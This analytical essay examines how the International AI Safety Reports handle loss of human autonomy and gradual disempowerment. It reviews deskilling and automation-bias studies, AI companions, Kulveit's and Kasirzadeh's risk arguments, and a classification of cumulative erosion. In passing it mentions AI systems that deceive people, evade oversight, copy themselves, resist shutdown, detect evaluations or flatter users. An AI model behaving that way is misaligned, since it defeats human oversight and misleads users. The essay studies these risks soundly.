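Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. Of the 13 doctors, six ended with lower rates, five with higher rates and two with about the same.

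The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. No comparison group worked without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors may also have improved with practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss. The measure also leaves out smaller polyps.

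Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish figure matters more to a hospital whose software suddenly fails than to one that gives up AI permanently. Another possible explanation is that the experienced doctors in Norway never relied on AI enough to lose skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

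Both studies tested software built only to find polyps. The Safety Report assesses general-purpose AI, so its most concrete evidence of lost skill comes from a kind of AI outside its scope. A doctor who uses a polyp detector hands over one narrow task, while someone who uses a chatbot for writing, planning and advice hands over many tasks, but less regularly. It is hard to say which would damage skills more.

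### Cognitive offloading and automation bias

Bengio and colleagues cite the Polish study as an example of what can happen with cognitive offloading, which is delegating mental work to a device or another person, as people do when they write a shopping list instead of memorising it. Offloading frees attention for other things, but it becomes a problem if people later need a skill they have let decline, or if they hand over the work before learning to do it.

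For AI tools more generally, the section relies on *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a study of 666 people. Those who used AI tools more scored lower on a scale of critical-thinking behaviours, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for at least part of this link. But the participants assessed themselves, and people can be poor judges of how carefully they think. The survey also can't show whether AI use weakens critical thinking, since people who dislike hard thinking may be quicker to use AI. Bengio and colleagues describe this research as nascent and ask for more studies.

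Zhou mentions *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with a more direct measure. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity while they wrote essays, and those who used ChatGPT showed the least neural engagement. Lower engagement is to be expected while a machine does part of the work. The result supports the idea that people offload some of their thinking when they write with a chatbot, but it is not evidence that they would write worse without one a year later.

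Automation bias can affect a decision even when the person's skills are intact. Research on aviation and monitoring, mostly with older automated systems, found that people typically err by overlooking a problem because the system hasn't flagged it, or by following the system's wrong advice. A caseworker at a benefits agency might miss a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it, or turn down a valid application because the software recommended rejecting it.

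*Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The evidence on effort is probably stronger, because researchers can randomly assign how much effort a correction takes but not people's attitudes.

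The result on effort doesn't necessarily show that people trusted the AI too much. An annotator may know that a label is wrong but leave it because fixing it is tedious. Warning her that AI makes mistakes would then achieve little, and her employer would do better to make correcting a label as quick as accepting it. Bengio and colleagues don't report how large either effect was. They note that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions, so a doctor might behave quite differently from an annotator.

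Another experiment in the section concerns authenticity. People who wrote with a chatbot's help produced texts that leaned towards the opinions it suggested, and their own opinions shifted the same way. They may well have regarded the new opinions as their own, which would make this kind of influence hard to detect by asking people.

The proposed remedies mostly try to keep people mentally engaged. Organisations can hold people accountable for decisions, make them think slowly before accepting a suggestion, or run "reliance drills" to check whether employees depend too much on AI. Schools can teach AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools effectively and to one's benefit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people have a reason to get round any measure that forces them to work without AI, because they often delegate work to it for convenience and the measure removes some of that benefit.

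### Emotional dependence and AI companions

The evidence on emotional dependence starts with figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. About 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or roughly a million people, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, as did 0.03 per cent of messages. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of weekly users, which Bengio and colleagues convert to about 490,000 people.

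These figures come from the company that sells the product, and outside researchers have little access to the conversations needed to check them. Bengio and colleagues also use the figure on attachment to support a stronger claim, that some users have developed or are at risk of "pathological emotional dependence". They define emotional dependence as involving intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission and persistent negative feelings, but a user can be unusually attached to a chatbot without any of these. The figures on psychosis don't show how many of these people would have been ill without using a chatbot.

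AI companions are chatbots designed for emotionally engaging conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner. In a survey of 404 regular users by Liu and colleagues (2025), the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots, followed by passing the time, reducing stress and seeking companionship. Companions could strengthen or weaken autonomy. A supportive relationship can give people the confidence to act on their own wishes, but a product that encourages addictive use may displace friends who would have offered a second opinion.

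Studies disagree about the effects of AI companions. Some find that heavy users are lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less involved with other people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports that users became less lonely, while a randomised study by Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. Bengio and colleagues cite one study of the companion app Replika as evidence both of harm from heavy use and of relief from loneliness.

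The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a conversation with an AI companion can make someone feel less lonely that evening even if a year of such conversations leaves them with fewer friends. Lonely people are also more likely to become heavy users, so heavy users would be lonelier on average even if the apps had no effect. Bengio and colleagues cite work on adolescents by Huang and colleagues (2024) to support the view that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier AI use. Researchers can deal with this problem by randomly assigning who gets a companion, but few such studies have run long enough to detect slow changes.

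The evidence on mental health is similarly early. Chatbots may amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable, and specialist chatbots can help somewhat with depression. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. By July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) described several severe incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs regardless of accuracy. These links do not prove that chatbots caused the incidents. But the panel also estimated that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, so even a rare effect would involve many people.

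### How individual losses might add up

All these studies measured individuals, recording whether a doctor found an adenoma, whether an annotator fixed a label, or how lonely a user felt. OpenAI's figures cover hundreds of millions of people but are still counts of individuals. None tested whether a hospital, company or electorate had less control over anything as a result.

The part on information environments comes closest to describing a shared harm. Bengio and colleagues discuss AI systems that introduce subtle errors or tell users what they want to hear, as well as some that help people talk constructively about divisive topics. They judge these effects mainly by whether individuals can still make informed decisions. The United Nations report describes a harm to a group, in which AI-generated content weakens a "shared reality" that public trust and democratic deliberation require.

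The Safety Report discusses the systemic effects that could follow from "widespread erosion of individual autonomy" in only four sentences, near the end of the section under "Evidence gaps". The summary at the start of the section doesn't mention these effects. Bengio and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) for the link between lost skills and weaker oversight of AI, and they add that institutions could become less accountable. Citing Kasirzadeh, they write that disruptions to individuals could accumulate across connected economic, political and social systems, "eventually crossing thresholds that trigger broader societal impacts". They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that empirical methods to detect or measure such effects are lacking.

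Thresholds matter because a society could absorb many small losses with little visible effect and then change quickly. Even without a sharp threshold, small losses can combine into a large one. Suppose ten doctors in a hospital use the same software, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing on a given day that an update has made it faulty. If they notice independently, all ten miss the fault on about 3 per cent of days. If years of relying on the software have cut each doctor's chance to 10 per cent, all ten miss it on about 35 per cent of days, roughly 12 times as often.

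The hospital can also do better than its doctors' average skill suggests. If nine doctors now notice the fault only 10 per cent of the time, but a tenth has kept up her skills and notices it 90 per cent of the time, the hospital misses it on only 4 per cent of days. Ten doctors who each noticed it 18 per cent of the time, which is the same average, would miss it on 14 per cent of days. A hospital therefore can't learn how safe it is from a study like the Polish one, however well designed, unless somebody also finds out how the remaining skill is distributed and who checks whose work.

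Individual effects add up most easily when they are in the same direction. In the writing experiment, people's opinions moved towards those the model suggested. If millions of voters write with the same model, its suggestions might shift many of their opinions slightly in one direction. In a close election, a shift too small for any voter to notice could change the result. The experiment doesn't show that this has happened, or that such a shift would last until polling day.

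"Highly speculative" covers two possibilities with different levels of support. Research on automation in aviation makes it plausible that people might oversee a system badly once they have lost the relevant skills or come to trust it too much. The section contains no measurements to support the further claim that such losses build up until they push a society over a threshold. But if researchers have no method for detecting such an effect, the fact that nobody has found one is little reassurance, and "speculative" describes the state of the research better than the size of the risk.

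Better methods seem feasible for single organisations. Bengio and colleagues mention reliance drills for employees, and something similar could work for an institution. An auditor could give a ministry an AI-drafted budget containing a serious mistake and see whether anyone who has to approve it catches the mistake. Yearly tests would show whether the ministry was getting worse at catching such mistakes. Measuring the effect on a whole society would be much harder, because its institutions affect each other and nobody can run a drill on all of them at once.

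### Individual autonomy and collective influence

The "Evidence gaps" passage assumes that harm to society would start with people who had lost some of their autonomy. But people can also lose their collective say without any of them thinking less clearly.

In a hypothetical city of 500,000 voters, the council gradually hands decisions about its budget, planning and school places to AI systems. The systems work well, and council meetings become a formality. The residents hardly use AI themselves. They read widely, argue well, and choose their own jobs, friends and beliefs. Each resident had only one vote in 500,000, so each has lost almost none of her ability to run her own life. A survey of individual autonomy before and after might find no change, even though the residents together no longer control how the city is run.

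The definition of agency can fairly be read to include the opportunity to act on one's choices, and on that reading the residents have lost some autonomy. But the loss is too small to detect in any one resident, and most of the studies in the section would not measure it, because they test skills, judgement and feelings, which are unimpaired here. People who think clearly have been denied a say before. British women, for example, could not vote for Parliament before 1918, and lessons in critical thinking would not have changed that.

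In a more current example, the United Nations panel's report warns that the concentration of AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability. This could happen without anyone becoming lonelier, less skilled or more credulous. The panel covers autonomy in a chapter with individual flourishing and child safety, and democracy in a separate chapter with human rights and information.

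Conversely, people can lose skills without losing power. Even if the Polish doctors did get worse at finding adenomas unaided, they could still decide how to treat a patient, and their hospitals could switch the software off. Most ministers could not draft a tax law without their officials, but they can reject a draft and replace the officials who wrote it. A population that relied on AI for much of its thinking might still have its votes, unions, property and courts. It might use them badly, but a government or company would have to take them into account.

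Each kind of loss can worsen the other. The benefits agency kept the formal power to switch off its system, but it could hardly use that power once nobody there could decide an application. In the city, residents whose votes no longer affect anything have less reason to follow the council's business, so in time they may become less competent to judge it. Evidence about individual skills is therefore relevant to collective influence, because losing skills is one possible cause of losing influence. The two losses still need different remedies, since AI literacy classes and reliance drills would do little to restore the residents' influence over the council, and a stronger right to vote would not help a doctor find an adenoma when the software is down.

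## The argument that human influence could erode cumulatively

The residents of the hypothetical city lost their say over one council, but they could still turn to a national government, a newspaper or a court. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors considered what would happen if people lost influence over the economy, culture and the state together, so that they could no longer use one to repair another. They argued that this process, which they called gradual disempowerment, could happen and might be permanent, but not that it was inevitable. They would count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

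### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a version of the paper for a machine learning conference, distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit alignment that comes from institutions' reliance on human participation. A government that let its people go hungry would eventually run short of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to feed them even if no minister cares about them. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because beliefs that stopped their followers from working or raising children tended to disappear with those followers.

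The second premise is that AI can replace this participation, including the judgement as well as the labour of people such as officials, editors, investors and soldiers. Economists who disagree about the future of work disagree largely about whether AI will become that capable.

Competition then rewards those who make the replacement, just as it can push insurers to let AI settle claims. A general who waits for human analysts may lose to one who uses AI instead, even if neither wants people to lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may make institutions better at things they already do against people's interests. For example, a lender that profits when customers misread a contract could use AI to find those most likely to do so.

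According to the fourth premise, losing influence in one system weakens people's ability to correct the others. People with lower wages have less to spend on newspapers, campaigns and lawyers. If most of what they read comes from AI systems that compete for their attention, they may be slower to notice a tax law that favours the owners of those systems. The law then leaves them with still less money.

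The last premise is that the loss of influence may become irreversible. People usually win influence back by withholding work, money or cooperation, but they would have lost that leverage. A country that wanted to return decisions to people might also have to accept being poorer and weaker than its rivals.

Human influence could erode without any AI system disobeying anyone or concealing anything. Obedience can even make the loss worse. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, but a drone that reliably follows orders would fire. The drone would also pass a safety test that checks whether it does what its operator wants.

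If the first four premises are true and the last is false, people could lose a great deal of influence and later recover it, which would be serious but not an existential catastrophe. If competition is weak, the process might never get far.

### A state that taxes AI instead of work

A hypothetical national budget shows how the first premise might work. The state collects 100 billion a year, half of it from taxes on labour. AI then reduces total labour income by 40 per cent, and the state makes up the shortfall by taxing the owners of AI systems.

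| Source of revenue | Before (billions) | After (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour | 50 | 30 |
| Taxes on AI owners | 10 | 30 |
| Everything else | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The example assumes that tax revenue from labour falls in proportion to labour income, but under progressive rates it could fall further. The example also assumes that revenue from other taxes does not fall, although people with lower wages would probably pay less tax on what they buy.

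The state's revenue is unchanged, so it can pay for the same schools and hospitals, but it now depends less on workers and more on AI owners. Before the change, a strike that stopped half of all labour income for a year would have cost the state 25 billion, while AI owners who moved half of their taxable profits abroad would have cost it 5 billion. After the change, either would cost it 15 billion.

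The owners would also find it easier to act together. If ten firms pay the 30 billion between them, a finance minister can meet all their chief executives in an afternoon. The average firm pays 3 billion, while the average person in a country with 20 million people of working age pays 1,500. If one such firm left, the treasury would lose as much as if two million people stopped paying.

This would show that citizens have lost influence only if governments listen to people roughly to the extent that they need their taxes, and if votes, courts and public opinion don't compensate. States that live off oil provide some support for this, since several tax their residents lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in most countries pay little tax on labour, yet politicians court them because they vote. Dependence on tax revenue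 is therefore probably one of several sources of citizens' influence, and it may matter most where the others are already weak.

Who holds influence also depends on who owns the firms. If most citizens hold shares in the ten firms through their pensions, the state still depends on them, as shareholders instead of workers. If a few families own the firms, those families gain the influence that workers lose. AI gains no influence in either case. The conclusion that humanity as a whole loses influence requires the further assumption that the owners eventually lose theirs too.

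### Decisive and accumulative risk

A year before Kulveit and his co-authors published their paper, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguished two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and large. The standard illustration is a superintelligent system told to make paperclips, which takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

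Her example of the accumulative kind is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of global wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and people can no longer tell real documents from fake ones. Then an AI-driven cyberattack, which a healthier society might have survived, shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

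Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it provides little evidence that the damage would be irreversible.

Her account and gradual disempowerment both involve slow change across connected systems, and people often cite them together, but they describe different dangers:

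| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One extremely capable AI system | Many AI systems, including misused and faulty ones | Many AI systems, which may all work as intended |
| What people lose first | Control of that system | Society's resilience to shocks | Influence over institutions |
| Triggering event | The system's own actions | Necessary | Unnecessary |
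| Possible end state | Extinction or unrecoverable decline | Collapse | A productive society that people no longer steer |

The most important difference between the two accounts is what happens if no crisis comes. In Kasirzadeh's account, a fragile society that avoids a trigger might still be able to rebuild its resilience. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose their remaining influence even if the power stations ran perfectly for a century. Stronger infrastructure would reduce the danger Kasirzadeh describes but do little to prevent that loss of influence.

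The harms in her scenario are also easier to recognise. Someone launches the cyberattack and someone spreads the fake documents, and many of the victims know they have been harmed. Gradual disempowerment may feel like progress for a long time, because each replacement makes something cheaper or better.

### Votes, property and legal rights

One objection is that people would keep their votes, property and legal rights even if nobody needed their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described very rough set of critical notes, makes this objection most fully about property. It accepts that wages might disappear, but argues that all income would still go to people if they own the capital and AI systems earn no wages. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could add more of them by building more computers, so competition might push their pay down to what it costs to run them. Governments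 could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people.

The notes apply the same reasoning to culture. AI might produce nearly everything that people watch and read, but people with money would still choose from it. Those who chose harmful things would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing.

The main reply about property is that it depends on a state to enforce it, as does any tax that supports people without capital. Somebody who loses her savings today can go back to work, but in an economy that has no use for her work, a change in the law could leave her with nothing. She would therefore need the state to be reliable just when, if the first premise is right, it had less reason to be. On culture, the reply is that what people watch and read influences their preferences, so if AI produces most of it, AI also helps determine what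 people will want next.

People who keep their votes and offices may not keep real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who has no practical say in how the government spends it. No monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, although nobody has abolished the power to do so. The example shows how a power can lapse, but it only partly fits gradual disempowerment. It looks more like a takeover than an erosion, because one English king was executed and another deposed before later monarchs gave up their powers quietly.

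The objection is strongest for the people at the top. Citizens may lose influence when the state no longer needs their work, but according to the notes, it is hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs. There are perhaps a few dozen of them. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Scenarios in which everybody loses influence even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment are, according to a guess in the notes, about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

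Defenders of the argument reply that leaders often serve their institutions more than they command them. A board may replace a chief executive who slows down for the good of humanity. Even leaders who all want to slow down must agree on how to share the gains, and no division is obviously fair. Some leaders might knowingly agree to give up power to AI after their deaths in exchange for holding it while they live.

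*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how competition might defeat such caution. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, people who worry about handing over decisions would found fewer AI companies and use less AI. Their share of the economy would shrink, so the views of the less worried would count for more, and most people might come to prefer AI that tells them all is well. This selection effect works even if nobody changes their mind. It would weaken if voters could apply the same rules to everyone.

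Neither side has shown how strong the competition would be. If the critics are right about the people at the top, most people could still lose their influence, but to other people rather than to AI. The remedies would then be closer to those for monopoly and oligarchy.

### AI that represents people's interests

If institutions stop needing people, people might still defend themselves with their own AI. Each citizen could have an AI system that reads new laws, warns them when a policy would harm them and negotiates on their behalf. The system might easily oversee processes that are too complex or too fast for a person to oversee. According to the notes, truthful, well-aligned AI would therefore remove much of the danger.

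In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) thinks that giving everybody an AI representative would help but would not be enough. As an illustration, he supposes that people hold 60 per cent of the agency in the world, companies 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. If everybody gets an AI representative, companies and states will get them too, and they can pay for stronger ones.

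A big company can already hire better lawyers than a customer who sues it, but those lawyers are human, and the customer or her lawyer might outsmart them. Kulveit expects this chance to shrink when the customer relies on a cheap model and the company uses the most expensive one available. Companies also have more to gain from replacing people with AI. At present a company relies on many employees, who misunderstand each other and delay decisions. Its AI systems could share information almost perfectly, while the AI systems of a million customers would still represent a million people with different wishes.

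People could reduce the gap by pooling their money, as members of a union or a consumer association do now. Nobody knows how much this would help. Kulveit admits that there is no good theory of how differences in AI ability affect the outcome of a negotiation, and that his group had to cut its experiments to almost nothing for lack of funding. His preferred remedy is a state committed to empowering its citizens. This is sensible, but his wider argument implies that such a state gets harder to maintain as it needs its citizens less, so citizens would have to secure it early.

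A related objection is that the process requires AI to be only slightly misaligned, which may not last. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, millions of AI systems might work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. They would either solve the problem or turn out to be so misaligned that the danger was an ordinary AI takeover. The reply is that it matters what the AI is aligned with. A ministry's AI could follow the ministry's instructions perfectly while the ministry served its citizens less and less. Better alignment would then make the ministry more effective at whatever it was doing.

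There is also a disagreement about values. According to the notes, keeping people in charge could be a grave mistake if AI made wiser and less selfish decisions than politicians do. After careful thought, people might agree to let AI decide, as they agree to let surgeons operate on them. But a patient can change surgeons, while people who had lost the means to take decisions back would have to hope that the AI stayed wise and that their own wishes never changed.

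### Whether institutions would adapt

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving much of the work until later, because a slow problem gives societies time to adapt, as they did to steam power, electricity and computers. Once the problem has started, people will understand it better and have better AI to help them, and their incentive to act will grow as more of them lose influence.

Jedlička (2026) goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios leave out most of what makes societies change course. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback that always makes matters worse. In their accounts, he writes, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise, protest and fight back, and other groups to organise against them. Countries might also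 adopt AI at different speeds, so some could learn from others' mistakes.

People's reactions also depend on their expectations. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will leave people powerless might lead voters to restrict it long before it could do so. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that comes from anticipating advanced AI.

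Jedlička's criticism is fair to most of the scenarios but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, although the overall trend is towards greater fragility. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance, but the government responds with more surveillance, which tends to support Jedlička's point that resistance never succeeds in these scenarios.

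Past adaptation is weaker evidence than it seems, because workers won part of it by threatening to strike, which would achieve little in a factory run by AI. People could still use votes, protests and boycotts, which have achieved a good deal on their own, but an important part of past adaptation happened when employers and governments needed the people who were complaining.

Slow problems are not always solved in time. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does harm. Scientists warned about climate change for decades while emissions kept rising. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly and without resistance, but he doesn't show that the resistance would succeed, and he thinks conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

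### Measuring and modelling the process

The claim is hard to test. If people still have influence in 2035, a defender can say that the process is slow, and if they have lost some, a critic can blame rich people or bad governments. Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection to her own account, that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She answers that the account's complexity is an advantage because it matches the world, and she calls for monitoring thresholds and early warning signs. But matching the world doesn't by itself make the account testable, and she leaves it to other research to determine where the thresholds are.

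Some parts of the argument could be tested separately. If the first premise is right, governments should become less responsive to ordinary citizens as they rely less on taxing those citizens' work, even where election rules stay the same. Researchers could test this by comparing countries over time. If responsiveness didn't change, that would count against the premise.

The work published so far mostly measures or models smaller parts of this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures how often conversations with an AI model could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, all three kinds of potential distortion became more common, especially after May 2025. Mild potential to distort beliefs was the most common and reached about 5 per cent by November 2025. These figures include conversations that could cause harm, whether or not they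 did. The trend may also reflect changes in who rates conversations and what they discuss. Like the studies of individual autonomy, this one can't show whether people have collectively lost any influence.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) comes closer to the argument because it involves more than one person. In its model, an AI assistant tries to increase its user's empowerment, roughly her ability to affect what happens next. The model adds up each person's empowerment over all future steps, giving later steps less weight. The assistant disempowers a bystander when it favours actions that raise the user's total and lower the bystander's.

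An assistant that helps its user can easily disempower a bystander when it controls a bottleneck. Suppose two people share a narrow corridor, and an assistant moves a crate out of its user's way and into the only other exit. The user can now go anywhere, but the bystander is trapped. Tests in simple grid worlds confirm that an assistant can reduce a bystander's empowerment while helping its user. These results support the claim that obedient AI can reduce people's influence, but the grid worlds have no courts or elections through which a bystander could object.

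*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment, for one person who receives advice from an AI system, as the gap between what she could have attained at the start and what she attains on the path she follows. If she could have secured an outcome worth 10 and ends up on a path worth 7, the gap is 3. The measure is meant to track her ability to steer events, not her luck, and advice that has no effect must count as giving the AI no power. A comparable measure for a whole society would be harder to define, because citizens want different things and one group's loss can be another's gain.

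*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions and estimates how many years pass before the loss of human influence becomes irreversible, with and without various reforms. The estimates depend heavily on how fast institutions lose their abilities, which the paper sets at 8 per cent a year. At that rate alone, an institution would lose half its capacity in a little over eight years. This would take about 23 years at 3 per cent, the lowest rate the paper tests, and a little over four years at 15 per cent, the highest.

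The evidence behind the 8 per cent is weak. One source cited for it reportedly found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15 per cent of a skill each month. Even 10 per cent a month would compound to a loss of 72 per cent in a year, far outside the range tested in the model. A short-term loss of individual skill may also be a poor guide to what happens in a ministry, which can hire new people and keep written records. The model is useful for comparing what different assumptions imply, but its dates shouldn't be read as forecasts.

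## Where cumulative erosion falls in the classification

Research on gradual disempowerment is young, and most of it models or measures only parts of the process, so it is reasonable for the International AI Safety Reports to give it fewer pages than cyberattacks. They could still treat it as a separate risk in a page or two that explains what the risk is, how good the evidence is and what anyone could do about it.

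### Five tests

A publication treats cumulative erosion as a separate risk if it defines the risk, gives it a section, assesses the evidence, describes mitigations and sets out the challenges for policymakers. These criteria mostly follow the reports' format. Bengio and colleagues explain in the introduction to the 2026 report that every section discusses evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers.

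A passage meets the test only if it concerns people's collective say over the economy, culture or government. The table uses "partly" for passages about something close to that.

| Test | Interim Report, May 2024 | Full report, January 2025 | Key Updates, October and November 2025 | Full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | No | Partly (passive loss of control) | No | Partly (passive loss of control, in a footnote and the glossary) |
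| Section | No | No | No | No |
| Assessment of evidence | No | No, but it notes that passive scenarios have had little study | No | Partly (four sentences on wider effects of eroded autonomy) |
| Mitigations | No | No | No | No, only for individual autonomy |
| Challenges for policymakers | No | No | No | No |

The two partial passes for a definition are generous, because passive loss of control is about people who stop overseeing AI systems, and a society could lose its collective say even if somebody oversaw every system. The partial pass for evidence depends on the "Evidence gaps" passage in the section on autonomy, where policymakers can at least learn that the wider effects are "highly speculative".

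The Interim Report doesn't count as even partly including cumulative erosion, because it mentions delegation only as something that makes loss of control more likely. The Key Updates deserve the least weight, since they cover new capabilities and safeguards and aren't meant to list risks.

Labour-market harm passes all five tests in 2026, but it failed the mitigations test in the Interim Report despite having a section and a good deal of evidence. A single failure is therefore a poor guide to how seriously the reports treat a risk. Cumulative erosion, by comparison, fails at least three tests in every edition and fully passes none.

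### A country of obedient AI systems

In a hypothetical country, every AI system does what its owner wants and stops when its owner tells it to. The port authority's system plans shifts and crane work so well that the authority no longer needs the dockers' goodwill and stops consulting their union. The national broadcaster's system writes most of the programmes, so fewer people decide what the country watches. A ministry used to draft regulations after months of meetings with local officials and residents' groups. Its system now drafts them from data, and the meetings have stopped. Everyone obeys the law, and most of the changes save money.

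Suppose that people lose 5 per cent of their remaining collective influence each year. They would keep 95 per cent after one year, about 60 per cent after ten and about 36 per cent after twenty. Nobody can measure influence this precisely, but losses that seem minor in any one year can add up. The owners keep control of their systems throughout. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues includes the further question of whether the owners would eventually lose control too, but the answer doesn't affect how this case is classified.

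The case is not malicious use, because nobody is trying to harm anyone, and it is not a malfunction, because each system works as its developer and owner intended.

Cumulative erosion also falls outside the definition of loss of control, which applies to systems one at a time. The port's, the broadcaster's and the ministry's systems are each under somebody's control, but nobody controls what all the systems do together. Restoring people's influence might be extremely costly, but under the 2026 definition this only matters once some system is outside anyone's control.

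Cumulative erosion fits the definition of systemic risk much better. The harm results from widespread deployment, and systems that can draft regulations are presumably capable enough to meet the 2026 wording. It also fits the January 2025 report's contrast between systemic risks and the risks of individual models, since an inspector could test every model in the country and find nothing wrong.

The port case is not passive loss of control if the port authority still checks its system's plans every morning, even though people have handed over decisions and human involvement has declined. The dockers have lost their say, but they never oversaw the system. The 2026 definition also refers to over-reliance, and the authority may rely on its system only as much as its accuracy justifies. The case would become passive loss of control if the authority stopped checking.

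The section on human autonomy only partly covers the case. Like the residents of the hypothetical city, the dockers have arguably lost some agency, but studies of individuals would probably find no loss.

The case meets the general definition of a systemic risk, but neither report has a section for it. Small changes would give it one. If the port's system refused an order to stop, the case would belong in the section on loss of control. If the supplier had given the system a hidden objective, the 2026 box on tampering would cover it. Job losses among the dockers would come under labour markets, and emotional dependence on a chatbot would come under autonomy. If a single company had sold AI to the port, the broadcaster and the ministry, the January 2025 report would have covered the case under market concentration.

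The reports' discussions of loss of control mention the possible end point of cumulative erosion, the marginalisation of humanity, as one of the worst outcomes. But their explanations of how that could happen are mostly about how AI systems might deceive people, evade oversight and copy themselves. The safeguards are based on those explanations, and none of them would detect a problem at the port.

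### Gradual change as a form of loss of control

One way to fit cumulative erosion into the classification is to widen the idea of loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) does this. It is a research agenda that followed a conference in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. The agenda is meant to complement the Safety Report, and some of the same people worked on both. Bengio and Stuart Russell sat on the agenda's steering committee; Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the January 2025 report, was one of its three lead writers; and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 report, contributed.

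The section on assessing loss of control includes a short paragraph new to this edition, in which Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control could also happen through "gradual, systemic changes" as AI systems gain more economic, cultural and governmental influence. They cite Kulveit and colleagues, and recommend research on gradual disempowerment and discussion among scientists and policymakers about how people can keep meaningful control over institutions.

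This puts the subject where policymakers worried about control are likely to look. But the definition of loss of control at the start of the same section requires AI systems to operate outside human control, and the obedient systems at the port don't. The paragraph would fit the definition only if the AI systems themselves gained influence that no owner could take back. It therefore describes a later stage of the process better than the years when influence passes from dockers and residents to owners.

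Most of the section is about measuring what individual AI systems can do. The researchers it cites test whether agents can replicate themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. A port's AI system that did none of these things would pass every test. The agenda also has a separate list of research-based priorities for policymakers. Its entry on loss of control covers clear red lines, tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being evaluated, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI. The entry does not cover human influence over institutions in general.

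In the agenda's chapter on societal resilience, Bengio and colleagues return to gradual disempowerment and propose institutions that would help prevent it, including market rules suited to AI participants; systems for reputation, mediation and contracts between agents; and bodies that give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour. Several of these proposals would make agents more trustworthy. A reputation system could show that the port's AI keeps its agreements with shipping companies, but it would give the authority no reason to consult the union again. New market rules might do more if they changed what competition rewards, for instance by making a port's licence depend on consultation. The agenda doesn't go into that much detail, and Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

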